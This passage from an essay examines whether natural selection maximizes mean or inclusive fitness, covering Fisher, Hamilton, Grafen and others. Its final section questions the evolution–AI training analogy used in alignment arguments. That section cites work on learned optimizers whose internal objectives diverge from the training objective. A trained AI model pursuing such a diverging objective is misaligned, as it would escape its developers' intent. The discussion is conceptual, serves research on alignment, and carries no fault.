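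The theorem relies on the idea of an average effect. In a variant of Ewens and Lessard's example, two copies of the favoured allele give a fitness of 1.2, one copy gives 1.0 and none gives 0.9. The first copy adds 0.1 and the second adds 0.2, so the amount a copy adds is not constant. Fisher therefore fitted the best straight line through the three fitnesses, giving more weight to more common genotypes. If 20% of the population have two copies, 40% have one and 40% have none, the line rises by about 0.143 per copy. This slope is the average effect of replacing the other allele with the favoured one.

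Additive genetic variance is the variance in fitness that the line accounts for. In this example it is 0.0114, out of a total variance of 0.0120. Fisher used the additive part because parents pass on single alleles, and a combination of alleles that benefits a parent may not reappear in its offspring.

Selection raises the favoured allele's share from 40% to 44%, which takes the average number of copies per organism from 0.80 to 0.88. At 0.143 per copy, these extra copies are worth 0.0114 in mean fitness. That amount is the partial change, the change in mean fitness that would follow if average effects stayed as they were. For populations that reproduce in separate generations, the theorem is:

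partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

Mean fitness is 1 in this example, so the two sides agree.

The theorem also applies to the helpers. When they are half the population, their fitness is 2.5, the non-helpers' fitness is 3.5, and the mean is 3. Everyone is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. With only two types and no mating, the line passes through both fitnesses and all the variance is additive. The partial change is therefore 0.25 / 3, or about +0.083. But mean fitness in fact falls by 0.167:

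| | Share of helpers | Fitness of a helper | Fitness of a non-helper | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.500 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.000 |
| After selection, with the old fitnesses | 0.417 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.083 |
| After selection, with the new fitnesses | 0.417 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.833 |

The second row differs from the first only because there are more non-helpers, who have the higher fitness. The third row takes account of the help that everyone has lost. The share of helpers has dropped by 0.083, and each organism's fitness depends on three times that share, so everyone loses 0.25. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, divide the total change in the same way:

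total change = (new population in old environment − old population in old environment) + (new population in new environment − new population in old environment)

Fisher called the second part the deterioration of the environment. He counted other members of the species, and even the other genes in the same body, as part of the environment. He expected the two parts nearly to cancel over long periods, because no species can grow or shrink indefinitely. A species that grew by 1% each generation would be about 21,000 times as numerous after a thousand generations.

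Frank and Slatkin use this idea to explain why clutch size (the number of eggs in a nest) doesn't seem to be increasing in birds, even though it varies genetically in many species and field studies usually find that larger clutches would mean higher fitness. One possible reason is that more aggressive birds win larger territories and can raise more young. Selection then makes the birds more aggressive, but the amount of land stays the same. A bird's territory depends on how aggressive it is compared with its neighbours, so when all of them become more aggressive, the average territory and the average clutch don't get larger.

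Grafen models limited space by dividing each genotype's number of offspring by the population's average. Mean fitness is then 1 in every generation, although the same alleles spread at the same speed as before. If we applied this division to the population with helpers, the helpers would disappear just as quickly, but mean fitness would stay constant.

### What the partial change measures

Everyone in this debate accepts the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the partial change is the effect of natural selection. If it is, selection always acts to increase mean fitness, and MAX-B still holds as a claim about what selection contributes.

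Frank and Grafen think that selection's effect on average fitness should exclude the changes in fitness that follow once selection has altered the population. Frank accepts that selection changes the environment by making some genes more common, but treats this as an indirect effect. In his view, selection acts at a given moment, under the conditions of that moment, and there is no other way to isolate it from everything else that happens in evolution. Grafen leaves the later changes out because they come after selection has acted, and he appeals to Darwin's point that selection has no foresight.

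Grafen also argues from a case with no selection. In the example with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, the partial change is 0.0114 however the organisms mate, but mean fitness actually rises by 0.0074 if they mate at random and by 0.0220 if each fertilizes itself. To explain the difference, he supposes that the three numbers are heights and that all the organisms are equally fit. Average height still falls by 0.004 under random mating and rises by 0.010 under self-fertilization, because mating rearranges the alleles. Selection can't cause these changes in height, so he concludes that it doesn't cause the similar gaps between the partial change and the actual change in mean fitness either.

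This argument works well for the effects of mating but doesn't cover the helpers, who don't mate. If helpers and non-helpers were equally fit, neither type would tend to replace the other and nobody would lose any help. The loss of 0.25 occurs only because selection removes helpers.

Birch makes this kind of objection to treating the partial change as selection's effect. In many populations, an allele's average effect depends on gene frequencies. When selection changes those frequencies, it also changes the average effects, and the partial change leaves out that second change. Grafen's point about foresight doesn't answer the objection, because selection can cause future consequences without foreseeing them. Birch therefore has the better case about cause and effect. Frank and Slatkin's weaker claim, that the usefulness of a particular division is a matter of taste, is easier to accept, and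 their clutch-size example shows that this division can be useful.

Ewens also denies that the partial change is the change due to selection. Birch reports that Ewens proposed a more modest interpretation in 2011, in which the partial change is the part of the change in mean fitness that one can calculate without knowing which organisms mate with which. That fits the example, where 0.0114 was the right figure for both kinds of mating.

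The philosopher Samir Okasha has tried to save more of Fisher's interpretation. According to Birch, Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is the change due to natural selection in a constant environment. In the helper example, we could keep the environment constant by maintaining a separate stock of organisms, half of them helpers, and letting the evolving population meet only members of this stock. Helpers would then always have a fitness of 2.5 and non-helpers 3.5. The non-helpers would still take over, but mean fitness would rise from 3 to 3.5.

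Birch objects that "environment" has to include the genotype frequencies in the evolving population itself, which Price found unnatural. Okasha answers that this is more natural if we consider a single allele, because all the other genes are part of its surroundings. Birch's main objection is that the proposal adds nothing to what biologists already knew. When fitness depends on how common the types are, selection can't act without changing the environment in this broad sense. Saying that selection raises mean fitness in a constant environment then just means that it does so when there is no frequency dependence and no interaction between genes. The experiment with the separate stock supports Birch, because it works by making the fitnesses constant. It shows what would happen in that arrangement, but mean fitness falls when helpers and non-helpers meet each other.

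### Mean fitness as a reference objective

An objective used to judge human motives should stay the same while those motives evolve. Mean number of offspring meets this requirement, but selection doesn't reliably raise it. The partial change in mean fitness described by Fisher's theorem is never negative, but it is calculated from each generation's own fitnesses. Price considered this "shifting standard" a grave defect and hoped for a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. Grafen replies that biology offers no such standard, since a new competitor or disease changes what counts as good design. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but accepting it means giving up the idea of one fixed quantity that selection always increases.

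In the helper example, every generation improves when judged by the conditions of its own time, yet mean fitness ends up at about half its starting value. A non-helper always has exactly one more offspring than a helper, so the partial change in each generation equals the fall in the share of helpers. As that share goes from 99% to zero, the partial changes add up to +0.99. The losses from reduced help are three times as large and add up to −2.97. The total change is −1.98, which takes mean fitness from 3.98 to 2.

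If mean fitness were the reference objective, helping would serve it and selection would work against it. So a mismatch between human motives and mean fitness wouldn't show that selection had favoured mean fitness and failed to give people matching motives, because selection may have favoured the mismatch. The same reasoning weakens Jacob Cannell's argument that humanity's large population is evidence that evolution aligned humans well. Selection doesn't in general favour what makes a species numerous, so a large population is weak evidence that its members want what selection favoured.

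Bourrat hopes to restore the link between selection and rising mean fitness by considering many local populations together over a longer timescale. A type's fitness may depend on which other organisms live nearby, but its average over a very large number of local populations should be almost constant. This could work if gains in some places balance losses in others, but it would help less if the same change happened everywhere, for example if every local population began with mostly helpers and lost them at the same rate.

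Biologists don't need a universal rule to explain well-adapted organisms. Birch points out that some traits come close to maximizing fitness among the available alternatives. He suggests working backwards from these traits to find out whether the special conditions for maximization held while they evolved. For a human motive, this would mean asking whether the fitnesses involved had stayed roughly constant for long enough. If they had, that would support treating the motive as a good solution to some past problem, but it would not make mean fitness the objective of human evolution as a whole.

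The failure of mean fitness as an objective doesn't refute Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument about AI, because he takes the objective to be relative inclusive fitness. Relative fitness compares an organism with the rest of its population. Its average across the population is always 1, so the population as a whole can't increase it. In the helper example, the non-helpers have the higher relative fitness in every generation. This objective would have to belong to individual organisms or their genes.

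## Whether organisms or genes maximize inclusive fitness

In the example with helpers, selection lowered the average number of offspring from 3.98 to 2, but it steadily raised the average when we leave out offspring that result from others' help. By this count, a helper has 1 offspring, because it has given up one of its two, and a non-helper has 2. The average rises from 1.01 to 2.00 as the helpers disappear. Because these organisms meet at random and help non-relatives, this count is their inclusive fitness. Biologists who think that organisms maximize something usually have inclusive fitness in mind.

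### Hamilton's accounting

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton wanted to explain how a trait could spread even though it reduced its bearer's own reproduction. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) starts from parental care. A gene that makes parents look after their young can spread because each of the young has an even chance of carrying it. A full sibling of a carrier has the same chance, so help for siblings could spread in the same way.

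Hamilton's inclusive fitness leaves out the help and harm an organism receives from neighbours and counts the help and harm it gives to relatives, weighted by relatedness (r). Relatedness is 1 for a clone, ½ for a full sibling, ¼ for a half-sibling, ⅛ for a first cousin and effectively 0 for distant relatives.

Suppose a bird raises four chicks, one of which survives only because the bird's brother brought food. The bird also helps its sister raise three more chicks than she could have raised alone. The bird's inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. The chick the brother saved counts towards his inclusive fitness instead, at half value.

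If helping costs an organism c offspring and gives a relative b more, it changes the helper's inclusive fitness by rb − c. Selection therefore favours the help when

rb > c

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors giving up offspring to help a relative if the relative's additional offspring, multiplied by relatedness, exceed the number given up. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more meets this condition, because ½ × 3 = 1.5. The same sacrifice for a half-sibling does not, because ¼ × 3 = 0.75. In Hamilton's model, an organism would give its life to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins. The rule also limits selfishness, since selection favors taking from a full sibling only if the taker gains more than half of what the sibling loses.

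Relatedness comes into the rule because selection changes the proportions of alleles. If 1,000 carriers of a rare helping allele each give up one offspring, and their full siblings have 3,000 more as a result, the population loses 500 copies of the allele, because half of the lost offspring would have inherited it. Half the siblings are carriers too, and half of their 1,500 extra offspring inherit the allele, which adds 750 copies. The rest of the help adds genes in roughly the proportions the population already has. Hamilton called this the diluting effect, and it affects how fast the allele spreads but not whether it does.

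Hamilton proved that when organisms only help one another, the population's mean inclusive fitness never falls in his model. When they also harm one another, he could prove less, because a change that at first raises mean inclusive fitness may carry the population past the maximum. He concluded that each organism should evolve so that it "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". His proof assumes random mating, and his use of relatedness is accurate only when selection is slow. He also assumed that an organism's effect on a neighbour doesn't depend on the neighbour's own genes, which became the most disputed of his simplifications.

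### What an organism controls

An organism's number of offspring depends partly on its neighbours, whose behaviour it can't choose. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, say that organisms can maximize a quantity only if they control it and selection favours genes that increase it. They argue that inclusive fitness meets both conditions because it counts only what each organism's own actions change.

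Wild and West were answering Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness". This measure includes the offspring an organism has because others helped it, and also adds the help it gives, so it counts some offspring twice. Suppose that helping a full sibling reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the sibling's by 1.5. On average, a carrier of a rare helping allele gains 0.75 from siblings who also carry it, loses 1 by helping, and is credited with 0.75 for the help it gives. The total is +0.5, but the allele declines, since ½ × 1.5 is less than 1. Fromhage and Jennions know about the double counting and propose correcting for it by comparing an organism's total with what it would have been if that organism alone had behaved differently. Wild and West reply that when this correction gives the right answer, two errors have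 cancelled out and the result is the one inclusive fitness already gave.

Fromhage and his colleagues also object to Hamilton's definition. A termite queen can't reproduce without her workers, so if we remove every offspring that is due to help, she has none left, and it seems that no termite should ever become a queen. Wild and West reply by imagining that a queen and a worker change places. If the breeder has f offspring, the queen would lose f and gain only rf by helping, so she does better as a queen unless the two are clones. They read Hamilton's definition as removing only the difference between an organism's social surroundings and the population's average, not the average itself.

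This answers the termite objection, but it makes the effect of an action on inclusive fitness depend on what everyone else is doing. Wild and West's model of dispersal is a good illustration. Offspring either stay where they were born and compete there, or leave and risk dying on the way. If a share z of them leave and a leaver dies with probability μ, then a slightly stronger tendency to leave changes inclusive fitness in proportion to

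r(1 − z) / (1 − μz) − μ

The first term is the value to relatives of having one fewer competitor. In an asexual plant with room for one adult at each site, all the seeds born at a site are clones, so r is 1. If half the seeds that leave die, the expression is +0.5 when no other seeds leave, zero when two thirds leave, and about −0.32 when 90% leave. Selection therefore takes the population to the point where two thirds of seeds leave, although leaving halves a seed's chance of surviving to compete. Whether leaving raises a seed's inclusive fitness depends on how many other seeds leave as well as on its own risk of dying.

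### Individuals at equilibrium

Ecologists who study behaviour often treat an animal as if it were choosing the best strategy open to it, without supposing that it reasons. Birch states the assumption behind this practice as two claims:

- **MAX-C:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype (its observable traits, including behaviour) that maximizes its individual fitness among the feasible options.
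- **MAX-D:** when a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably drives it towards such a point, even if something else keeps it from getting there.

These claims can hold in cases where the claims about mean fitness failed. For example, once half the birds in the hawk-dove game are hawks, no bird could do better by switching, given what the others do. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. Similarly, each non-helper would lose an offspring by starting to help.

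Inheritance can also keep many organisms from having the fittest combination of genes. The sickle-cell allele affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. For illustration, let fitness be 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. At equilibrium, the sickle-cell allele makes up 20% of all copies of the gene. With random mating, 64% of people then have no copies, 32% have one and 4% have two, and mean fitness is 0.84.

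The allele frequencies stop changing because the two alleles have the same average fitness. A copy of the common allele is paired with another common allele 80% of the time, so its average fitness is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. The average for a sickle-cell copy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. This equilibrium is stable, but 68% of people lack the fittest genotype, which contradicts MAX-C.

A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would meet MAX-C's requirement perfectly, but it wouldn't last:

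| Generation | Sickle-cell allele | People with the fittest genotype | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 40% | 48% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 34% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Eventually | 20% | 32% | 0.84 |

The first drop is due to mating, which produces people with two copies and people with none. From then on, selection raises mean fitness, as it does whenever a single gene has constant fitnesses and mating is random. But selection also reduces the share of people with the best genotype from 50% to 32%, so MAX-D fails as well. In this example, the equilibrium claim about the population holds and the one about individuals fails, which is the reverse of the hawk-dove game.

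### Grafen's links

Alan Grafen has tried to put the idea of organisms as maximizers on a mathematical footing, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. He describes selection with an equation that George Price published in 1970:

Δp̄ = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] / w̄

Here p is an organism's score for some inherited property, such as the fraction of its copies of a gene that are a particular allele, and w is its number of offspring. A bar marks a population average. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if organisms with higher scores tend to have more offspring. The other term, E(w × Δp), is the average difference between a parent's score and the score it passes on, weighted by the parent's number of offspring. This term is zero if inheritance is fair and there is no mutation.

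When half the population in the earlier example were helpers, helpers had a fitness of 2.5 and non-helpers 3.5. Scoring helpers 1 and non-helpers 0 gives a covariance between score and fitness of −0.25. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 3 gives −0.083, which matches the subsequent fall in the share of helpers from 50% to 41.7%.

Grafen describes maximization with tools from economics, namely a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to make as large as possible. Two further ideas connect the two halves. There is scope for selection if the average of some possible inherited score would change in the next generation, even if no actual gene corresponds to that score. There is potential for positive selection if selection would have favoured some feasible phenotype that is absent. Grafen then proves four links:

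1. If every organism is doing the best it can, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all of them fall short equally, there is potential but no scope.
3. If they differ in how well they do, there is scope, and the change in each allele's frequency equals its covariance with the quantity in question.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism is doing the best it can.

Grafen's 2002 proof used an organism's own expected number of offspring, relative to the population average, and assumed that organisms don't affect one another. In 2006 he showed that the links also hold for social behaviour if the quantity is inclusive fitness. He still assumed fair inheritance and no mutation, and he left out frequency-dependent selection. Andy Gardner and John Welch later suggested treating the population's current mixture of types as part of its members' shared environment. Birch notes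 that the best strategy can then change whenever the mixture does, but he thinks this may be unavoidable.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C or MAX-D. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, allele frequencies are stable but people still differ in fitness, so some possible score would change and there is scope for selection in Grafen's sense. In the population where everyone has one copy, there is neither scope nor potential, but the population is about to move away from that state. So the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases and concedes that they may call the meaning of the links into question.

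MAX-D also needs evidence that improvements accumulate, which the links don't provide. The bacteria that make a toxin, stop making it and then make it again satisfy the third link at every step, although the population keeps returning to where it began. Birch's criticism seems right, because Grafen's links relate present differences in fitness to present changes in alleles, and organisms come to look designed for maximizing fitness only if those changes add up over many generations. The links may still be useful for another purpose, which Grafen has proposed, as have Samir Okasha and Cedric Paternotte. They limit what could count as an organism's fitness, and inclusive fitness meets those limits.

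### The streetcar reply

Peter Hammerstein uses mutation to defend MAX-C. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before reaching the end of the line. The details of inheritance determine the temporary stops, and the sickle-cell equilibrium would be one of them. Eventually a mutation may overcome the genetic constraint, for example an allele that protects all its carriers against malaria and causes no anaemia. With mean fitness at 0.84, an allele that gave every carrier a fitness of 1 would increase in frequency by about 19% per generation while it was rare. Hammerstein argues that the final stop will be a Nash equilibrium, where no feasible mutant can do better. MAX-C then holds if "stable" describes only final stops.

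As Birch points out, Grafen can't use this reply because his proofs exclude mutation. The reply also requires that the right mutation be possible and that the environment stay the same until it appears and spreads. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose mathematical results support the streetcar picture, expect populations in newly colonized surroundings to be near a short-term equilibrium instead. Their caution applies to people, who have moved into many new environments and changed them repeatedly. The streetcar theory gives a reason to expect well-designed eyes, which have served much the same purpose for a very long time, but less reason to expect that a human motive is the best possible one for inclusive fitness, even in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

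### When effects do not add up

In a Nash equilibrium, each organism's strategy is also best only given what the others do, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose that organisms meet in pairs and have two offspring each if neither helps. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the partner's by 1.5, and if both help, each has 1 more on top of these changes. An organism's partner is of its own type with probability 0.3 and is otherwise a random member of the population.

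| Share of helpers | Helpers whose partner helps | Fitness of a helper | Non-helpers whose partner helps | Fitness of a non-helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 2.100 | 14% | 2.210 |
| 35.7% | 55% | 2.375 | 25% | 2.375 |
| 50% | 65% | 2.625 | 35% | 2.525 |

If helpers initially make up more than about 36% of the population, they take over and everyone ends with 3.5 offspring. Below that share, they disappear and everyone ends with two. Rare mutants of the other type can't spread in either final population. Two populations with the same feasible options and payoffs can therefore evolve towards opposite behaviour, depending on their initial share of helpers, so inclusive fitness doesn't single out either behaviour as the goal of selection.

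The simplest version of Hamilton's rule gives the wrong answer here. Without the bonus, rb is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is less than the cost of 1, so helping should never spread. The economist Matthijs van Veelen uses a longer rule due to David Queller. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, derives it for cases in which the effect of help depends on whether the partner helps too. If d is the bonus and p is the share of helpers, helping spreads when

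rb + [r + (1 − r)p]d > c

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. With these numbers the condition is 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.7p > 1, or p > 0.357.

Defenders of the short rule can also save it by calculating b and c afterwards, from the best straight-line relation between an organism's fitness, its own behaviour and its partner's. In this example, when 20% of the population help, the fitted cost is about 0.66 and the fitted benefit about 1.84. Relatedness times benefit (rb) is then 0.55, which is less than the cost, and helpers decline. At 50%, the fitted cost is 0.5 and the benefit is 2, so rb is 0.6, which is more than the cost, and helpers increase. With these fitted values, the rule always gives the right direction of change, but both values depend on how common helpers are.

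Biologists have argued for years about how much this matters. Van Veelen quotes one side as writing that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", and the other as claiming that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Three critics, Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson, argued in 2013 that one usually can't divide an organism's offspring into portions caused by different individuals, as Hamilton's accounting requires. They added that fitting b and c after selection has acted neither predicts what selection will do nor explains what it did. Gardner and Stuart West, who defend inclusive fitness, hold that it is the only quantity general enough to describe what organisms appear designed to maximize.

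Van Veelen thinks both sides have misjudged what generality can prove. The fitted rule is true of any population, but so is a simpler rule that ignores partners and attributes all differences in fitness to an organism's own behaviour. The simpler rule also gets the direction of selection right, but nobody uses it for social traits because it hides the fact that relatives are helping one another. Van Veelen argues that the same reason counts against using the short version of Hamilton's rule when there is a bonus for helping together, and that biologists should choose the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. This seems the best way to settle the argument about the rule itself. It gives defenders a true rule of Hamilton's kind for every case, but supports the critics' complaint that being true of every case doesn't make a rule informative.

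Wild and West defend inclusive fitness by arguing that it can deal with such bonuses, for instance by dividing them equally between the two partners. If we leave aside competition between neighbours, which their model includes, this reduces the cost in our example from 1 to 0.5 and raises the benefit from 1.5 to 2. These are the fitted values for a population in which half are helpers. They suit Wild and West's question of whether helping will be the more common behaviour in the long run when its effects on fitness are small. But these values don't show that a population with 20% helpers will lose its helpers. Wild and West call inclusive fitness an approximation when effects don't add up, though perhaps an indispensable one.

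The approximation can be very good for small effects, and biologists have used it successfully to study sex ratios, dispersal and altruism. But the claim that organisms maximize inclusive fitness then means that they tend to behave well by a standard that depends partly on the rest of the population. This is weaker than Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, since he compares relative inclusive fitness to a loss function and treats it as a single objective that stays fixed throughout their evolution.

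### Organisms, lineages and genes

Organisms may also not be the maximizers. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues recommend describing selection's immediate effects through the births, deaths and growth of organisms, but its long-term results through lineages of genes. One reason is that the average number of offspring doesn't by itself determine whether a new allele survives. If its carriers average 1.02 offspring, the allele has about a 4% chance of escaping early extinction when the variance in offspring number is 1, but a 2% chance when the variance is 2.

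Their example of a desert-like environment, where seeds that germinate in a drought year die without leaving any seeds, shows the difference between organisms and lineages more clearly. Suppose that good years and droughts are equally common, that a seed which germinates in a good year leaves four seeds, and that dormant seeds always survive. A plant type whose seeds all germinate in their first year has the highest average, two seeds per seed each year, but the first drought wipes it out. If only a third germinate each year, the type doubles in a good year and shrinks to two thirds in a drought, so it grows by a third over one good year and one drought. Each seed either germinates or stays dormant, so the successful strategy is a property of the whole lineage. In a good year, the dormant seeds do worse than those that germinate.

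The interests of a lineage of genes can also conflict with those of every organism that carries it. House mice have a stretch of chromosome called the t-haplotype. Males with one copy pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, instead of half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. In many versions of the haplotype, embryos with two copies die.

Suppose that male carriers pass on the haplotype 90% of the time and female carriers 50%, and that it has no other effects. While it is rare, the number of carriers grows by 40% each generation. It stops spreading when two thirds of adult mice are carriers and a fifth of all embryos die. A male carrier then loses 30% of his young, on average, while a male without the haplotype loses none. Wild mice carry it less often than simple models like this one predict, so something else must hold it back. The haplotype has become common by making many more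 copies of itself than a fair gene would, although it reduces the number of surviving offspring its carriers have.

Some genes of this kind can spread until no alternative remains. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner in the cells that make eggs or sperm, and researchers have built such drives to control mosquitoes. Suppose that organisms with one copy of a hypothetical drive pass it to 90% of their offspring, and that fitness is 1 without the drive, 0.85 with one copy and 0.7 with two. When the drive makes up half of all copies of the gene, Price's equation separates two effects. Carriers have fewer offspring, which by itself would lower the drive's share by about 4 percentage points. Biased inheritance raises it by 20 points, so the drive goes from 50% to about 66% in one generation. Eventually it replaces the alternative completely, and every organism then has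 a fitness of 0.7.

Grafen's links assume fair inheritance, so they don't apply to such a gene. A defender of inclusive fitness could say that most genes do follow fair rules, and that selection on the rest of the genome acts against those that don't. This argument has some force. An allele elsewhere in the mouse genome that made the t-haplotype's inheritance fair would reduce the share of young lost by a male carrying the haplotype from 30% to about 17%, so selection would tend to favour it. This is one reason organisms usually look as if their parts had a common purpose. But the t-haplotype and the allele that makes its inheritance fair are both products of natural selection, and what increases one reduces the other.

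Selection can favor different actions for different genes in the same organism, even when all of them follow fair rules of inheritance. If two half-siblings have the same mother but different fathers, a gene that one inherited from the mother has an even chance of being in the other, while a gene from the father has almost none. Suppose one can give up a single offspring so that the other has three more. The balance is ½ × 3 − 1 = +0.5 for the maternal gene and −1 for the paternal gene. Hamilton's rule for the whole organism averages the two relatednesses to ¼ and gives −0.25. Selection can act on this difference because some mammalian genes are active only when they come from a particular parent. In mice, for example, the gene *Igf2* makes the fetus grow larger and is active mainly in the copy from the father, whose genes the mother's later young may not share.

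Gardner and Welch extended Grafen's comparison with a maximizing agent from organisms to single genes. This suits the t-haplotype better, but it gives each gene its own objective. "Inclusive genetic fitness" may therefore mean the inclusive fitness of a person or the success of a particular gene in that person. What increases one usually increases the other, so the phrase seldom causes trouble in biology. If a human gene drive appeared, however, a person who cared only about their own inclusive fitness would try to get rid of it, and the drive would spread more if they failed.

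## How a training loss differs from fitness

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the technical vocabulary for comparing evolution with AI training. They define a base optimizer as a process that searches possible systems for one that does well by some criterion, called the base objective. In AI training, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent and the base objective is the training loss. If the system found is itself an optimizer, it has its own objective, which may not match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms by their inclusive fitness.

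This definition applies only if the process uses a criterion. A training loss is clearly such a criterion. Whether fitness is one too depends on what happens in a single step of training and of natural selection.

### One step of each process

Consider a model with one adjustable number, θ. For the input 2 its output is 2θ, and its developers want the output to be 6. They might choose the squared error as the training loss:

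L(θ) = (2θ − 6)²

If θ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The training program also works out the slope of the loss, 4(2θ − 6), which is −16 here, so a larger θ would lower the loss. The program then applies the update rule

θ′ = θ − η × slope

where η is a small number called the learning rate. With η = 0.05, θ rises from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. For a language model, the program does this to billions of numbers at once, using the average slope over a small sample of the training examples.

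In the earlier flowering example, the early allele starts at 10% of all copies, with a fitness of 1.2 against its rival's 1.0. Mean fitness is 1.02, so the allele's share in the next generation is 10% × 1.2 / 1.02, or about 11.8%. Biologists often use a continuous version of this rule, the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is mean fitness. A type spreads when its fitness is above the mean. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) points out that a type whose share is zero stays at zero, so new types have to come from outside the equation, for example through mutation.

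| | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the score is about | One model's outputs on some examples | How many copies a variant can expect to leave |
| Where the score exists | In the training program, as a formula and a number | In biologists' calculations, if they make any |
| How the system changes | The program adjusts the numbers inside the model | Some variants become more common |
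| Who can alter the score | Developers, by editing the formula | Nobody directly, though new surroundings or neighbours can change it |

The two processes also differ in which changes are possible. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write both in the same form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for a model's parameters or a population's average traits. The force f is how steeply performance rises with each parameter or trait, and the metric M determines how far θ moves in response. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In plain gradient descent, M multiplies every part of the force by the same learning rate, while in natural selection it depends on how much the traits vary in the population.

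Suppose fitness rises by 3 for each unit of running speed and by 1 for each unit of fur length, every animal runs equally fast, and fur length has a variance of 2. Selection then changes average fur length by 2 × 1 = 2 and average speed by 0 × 3 = 0. Gradient descent doesn't need a population in which some animals are already faster, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it would change speed by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and fur length by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

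Two processes can follow the same equation without having the same kind of objective. Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", and it also covers how people should revise their beliefs given new evidence. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and sees it land heads, should raise the probability of "two-headed" from 1/2 to 2/3. The arithmetic is the same as for one generation of selection in which "two-headed" has a fitness of 1 and "fair" has a fitness of 0.5, which are the chances of heads under each hypothesis. The average chance of heads rises from 0.75 to 0.83, just as mean fitness would, but the person wasn't trying to make heads more likely.

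Frank does identify one difference that bears on objectives. Most learning algorithms start with the current state and a rule for change, such as a performance function, and compute the next state. A biologist can instead observe the old and new frequencies and define relative fitness as their ratio, which in the flowering example is 11.8 / 10, or about 1.18. Philosophers who regard fitness as a propensity would say the ratio is only evidence of fitness. Even so, the process did not need to evaluate a fitness function to produce the new frequencies.

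### Four senses of "explicit"

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls fitness a very exact and very simple loss function, which suggests that fitness is explicit in the way a training loss is. An objective may be explicit because someone wrote it down, something computes it at each step, it directs the update, or someone chose it. A training loss normally has all four properties.

Fitness wasn't written down anywhere before biologists began to define it, and they still use several formulas that can disagree. Nobody chose it either. One might argue that a population computes fitness, with the next generation as the result. But in that sense a falling stone computes its path, and the word no longer picks out processes that have an objective. (Gradient descent doesn't strictly need the value of the loss. The program could have found the slope of −16 without ever calculating 16, but it would still have calculated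 that slope from the loss function.)

Fitness is the best candidate for what directs the update, because differences in fitness determine which types spread in the replicator equation. But the case for fitness is weaker than the case for a training loss. Developers can replace the squared error with the absolute error, |2θ − 6|, without changing the model or the example. The slope at θ = 1 is then −2 instead of −16, and the same learning rate takes θ to 1.1 instead of 1.8. To change a moth's fitness, one would have to change the moth or its surroundings, including the other moths. The loss function is a separate part of the training set-up, whereas fitness summarizes how all the parts of a moth's situation affect its reproduction.

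So fitness satisfies at most one of the four senses, which makes human evolution a poor example of training on an exact loss function. Yudkowsky concludes that such training needn't give the resulting mind a representation of the function. That could still be true, and evidence from machine learning supports it more directly.

### What the trained system contains

When training on the single example ends, θ is 3, or very close to it. The loss function, squared error, determined every change to the model but is not part of the result. Training with the absolute error would have led to the same number, in twenty steps of 0.1.

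A large network could represent its loss, but it can reach a low loss without doing so. Language models can often explain what a loss function is, because their training texts discuss the subject. They can define inclusive fitness too. But a model can know about an objective without pursuing it, just as a biologist can understand inclusive fitness and still use contraception.

A network may also learn the task without representing the loss. In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic, or addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers looked inside it and found that it had learned a method for modular addition. The pessimist replies that this success depends on the data and the method of search. The shortest program that adds correctly for every input up to some very large number will probably also work for larger inputs, but that doesn't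 show that a mind trained on human approval will want what people hoped it would.

Both points are reasonable, and neither depends on evolution. The example of θ shows that gradient descent can have an objective that leaves no trace in its product. So the absence of fitness from human motives doesn't show that natural selection had no objective, or that human evolution went wrong in some unusual way. Finding out whether selection had an objective requires examining selection itself.

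### Where the mathematics agrees

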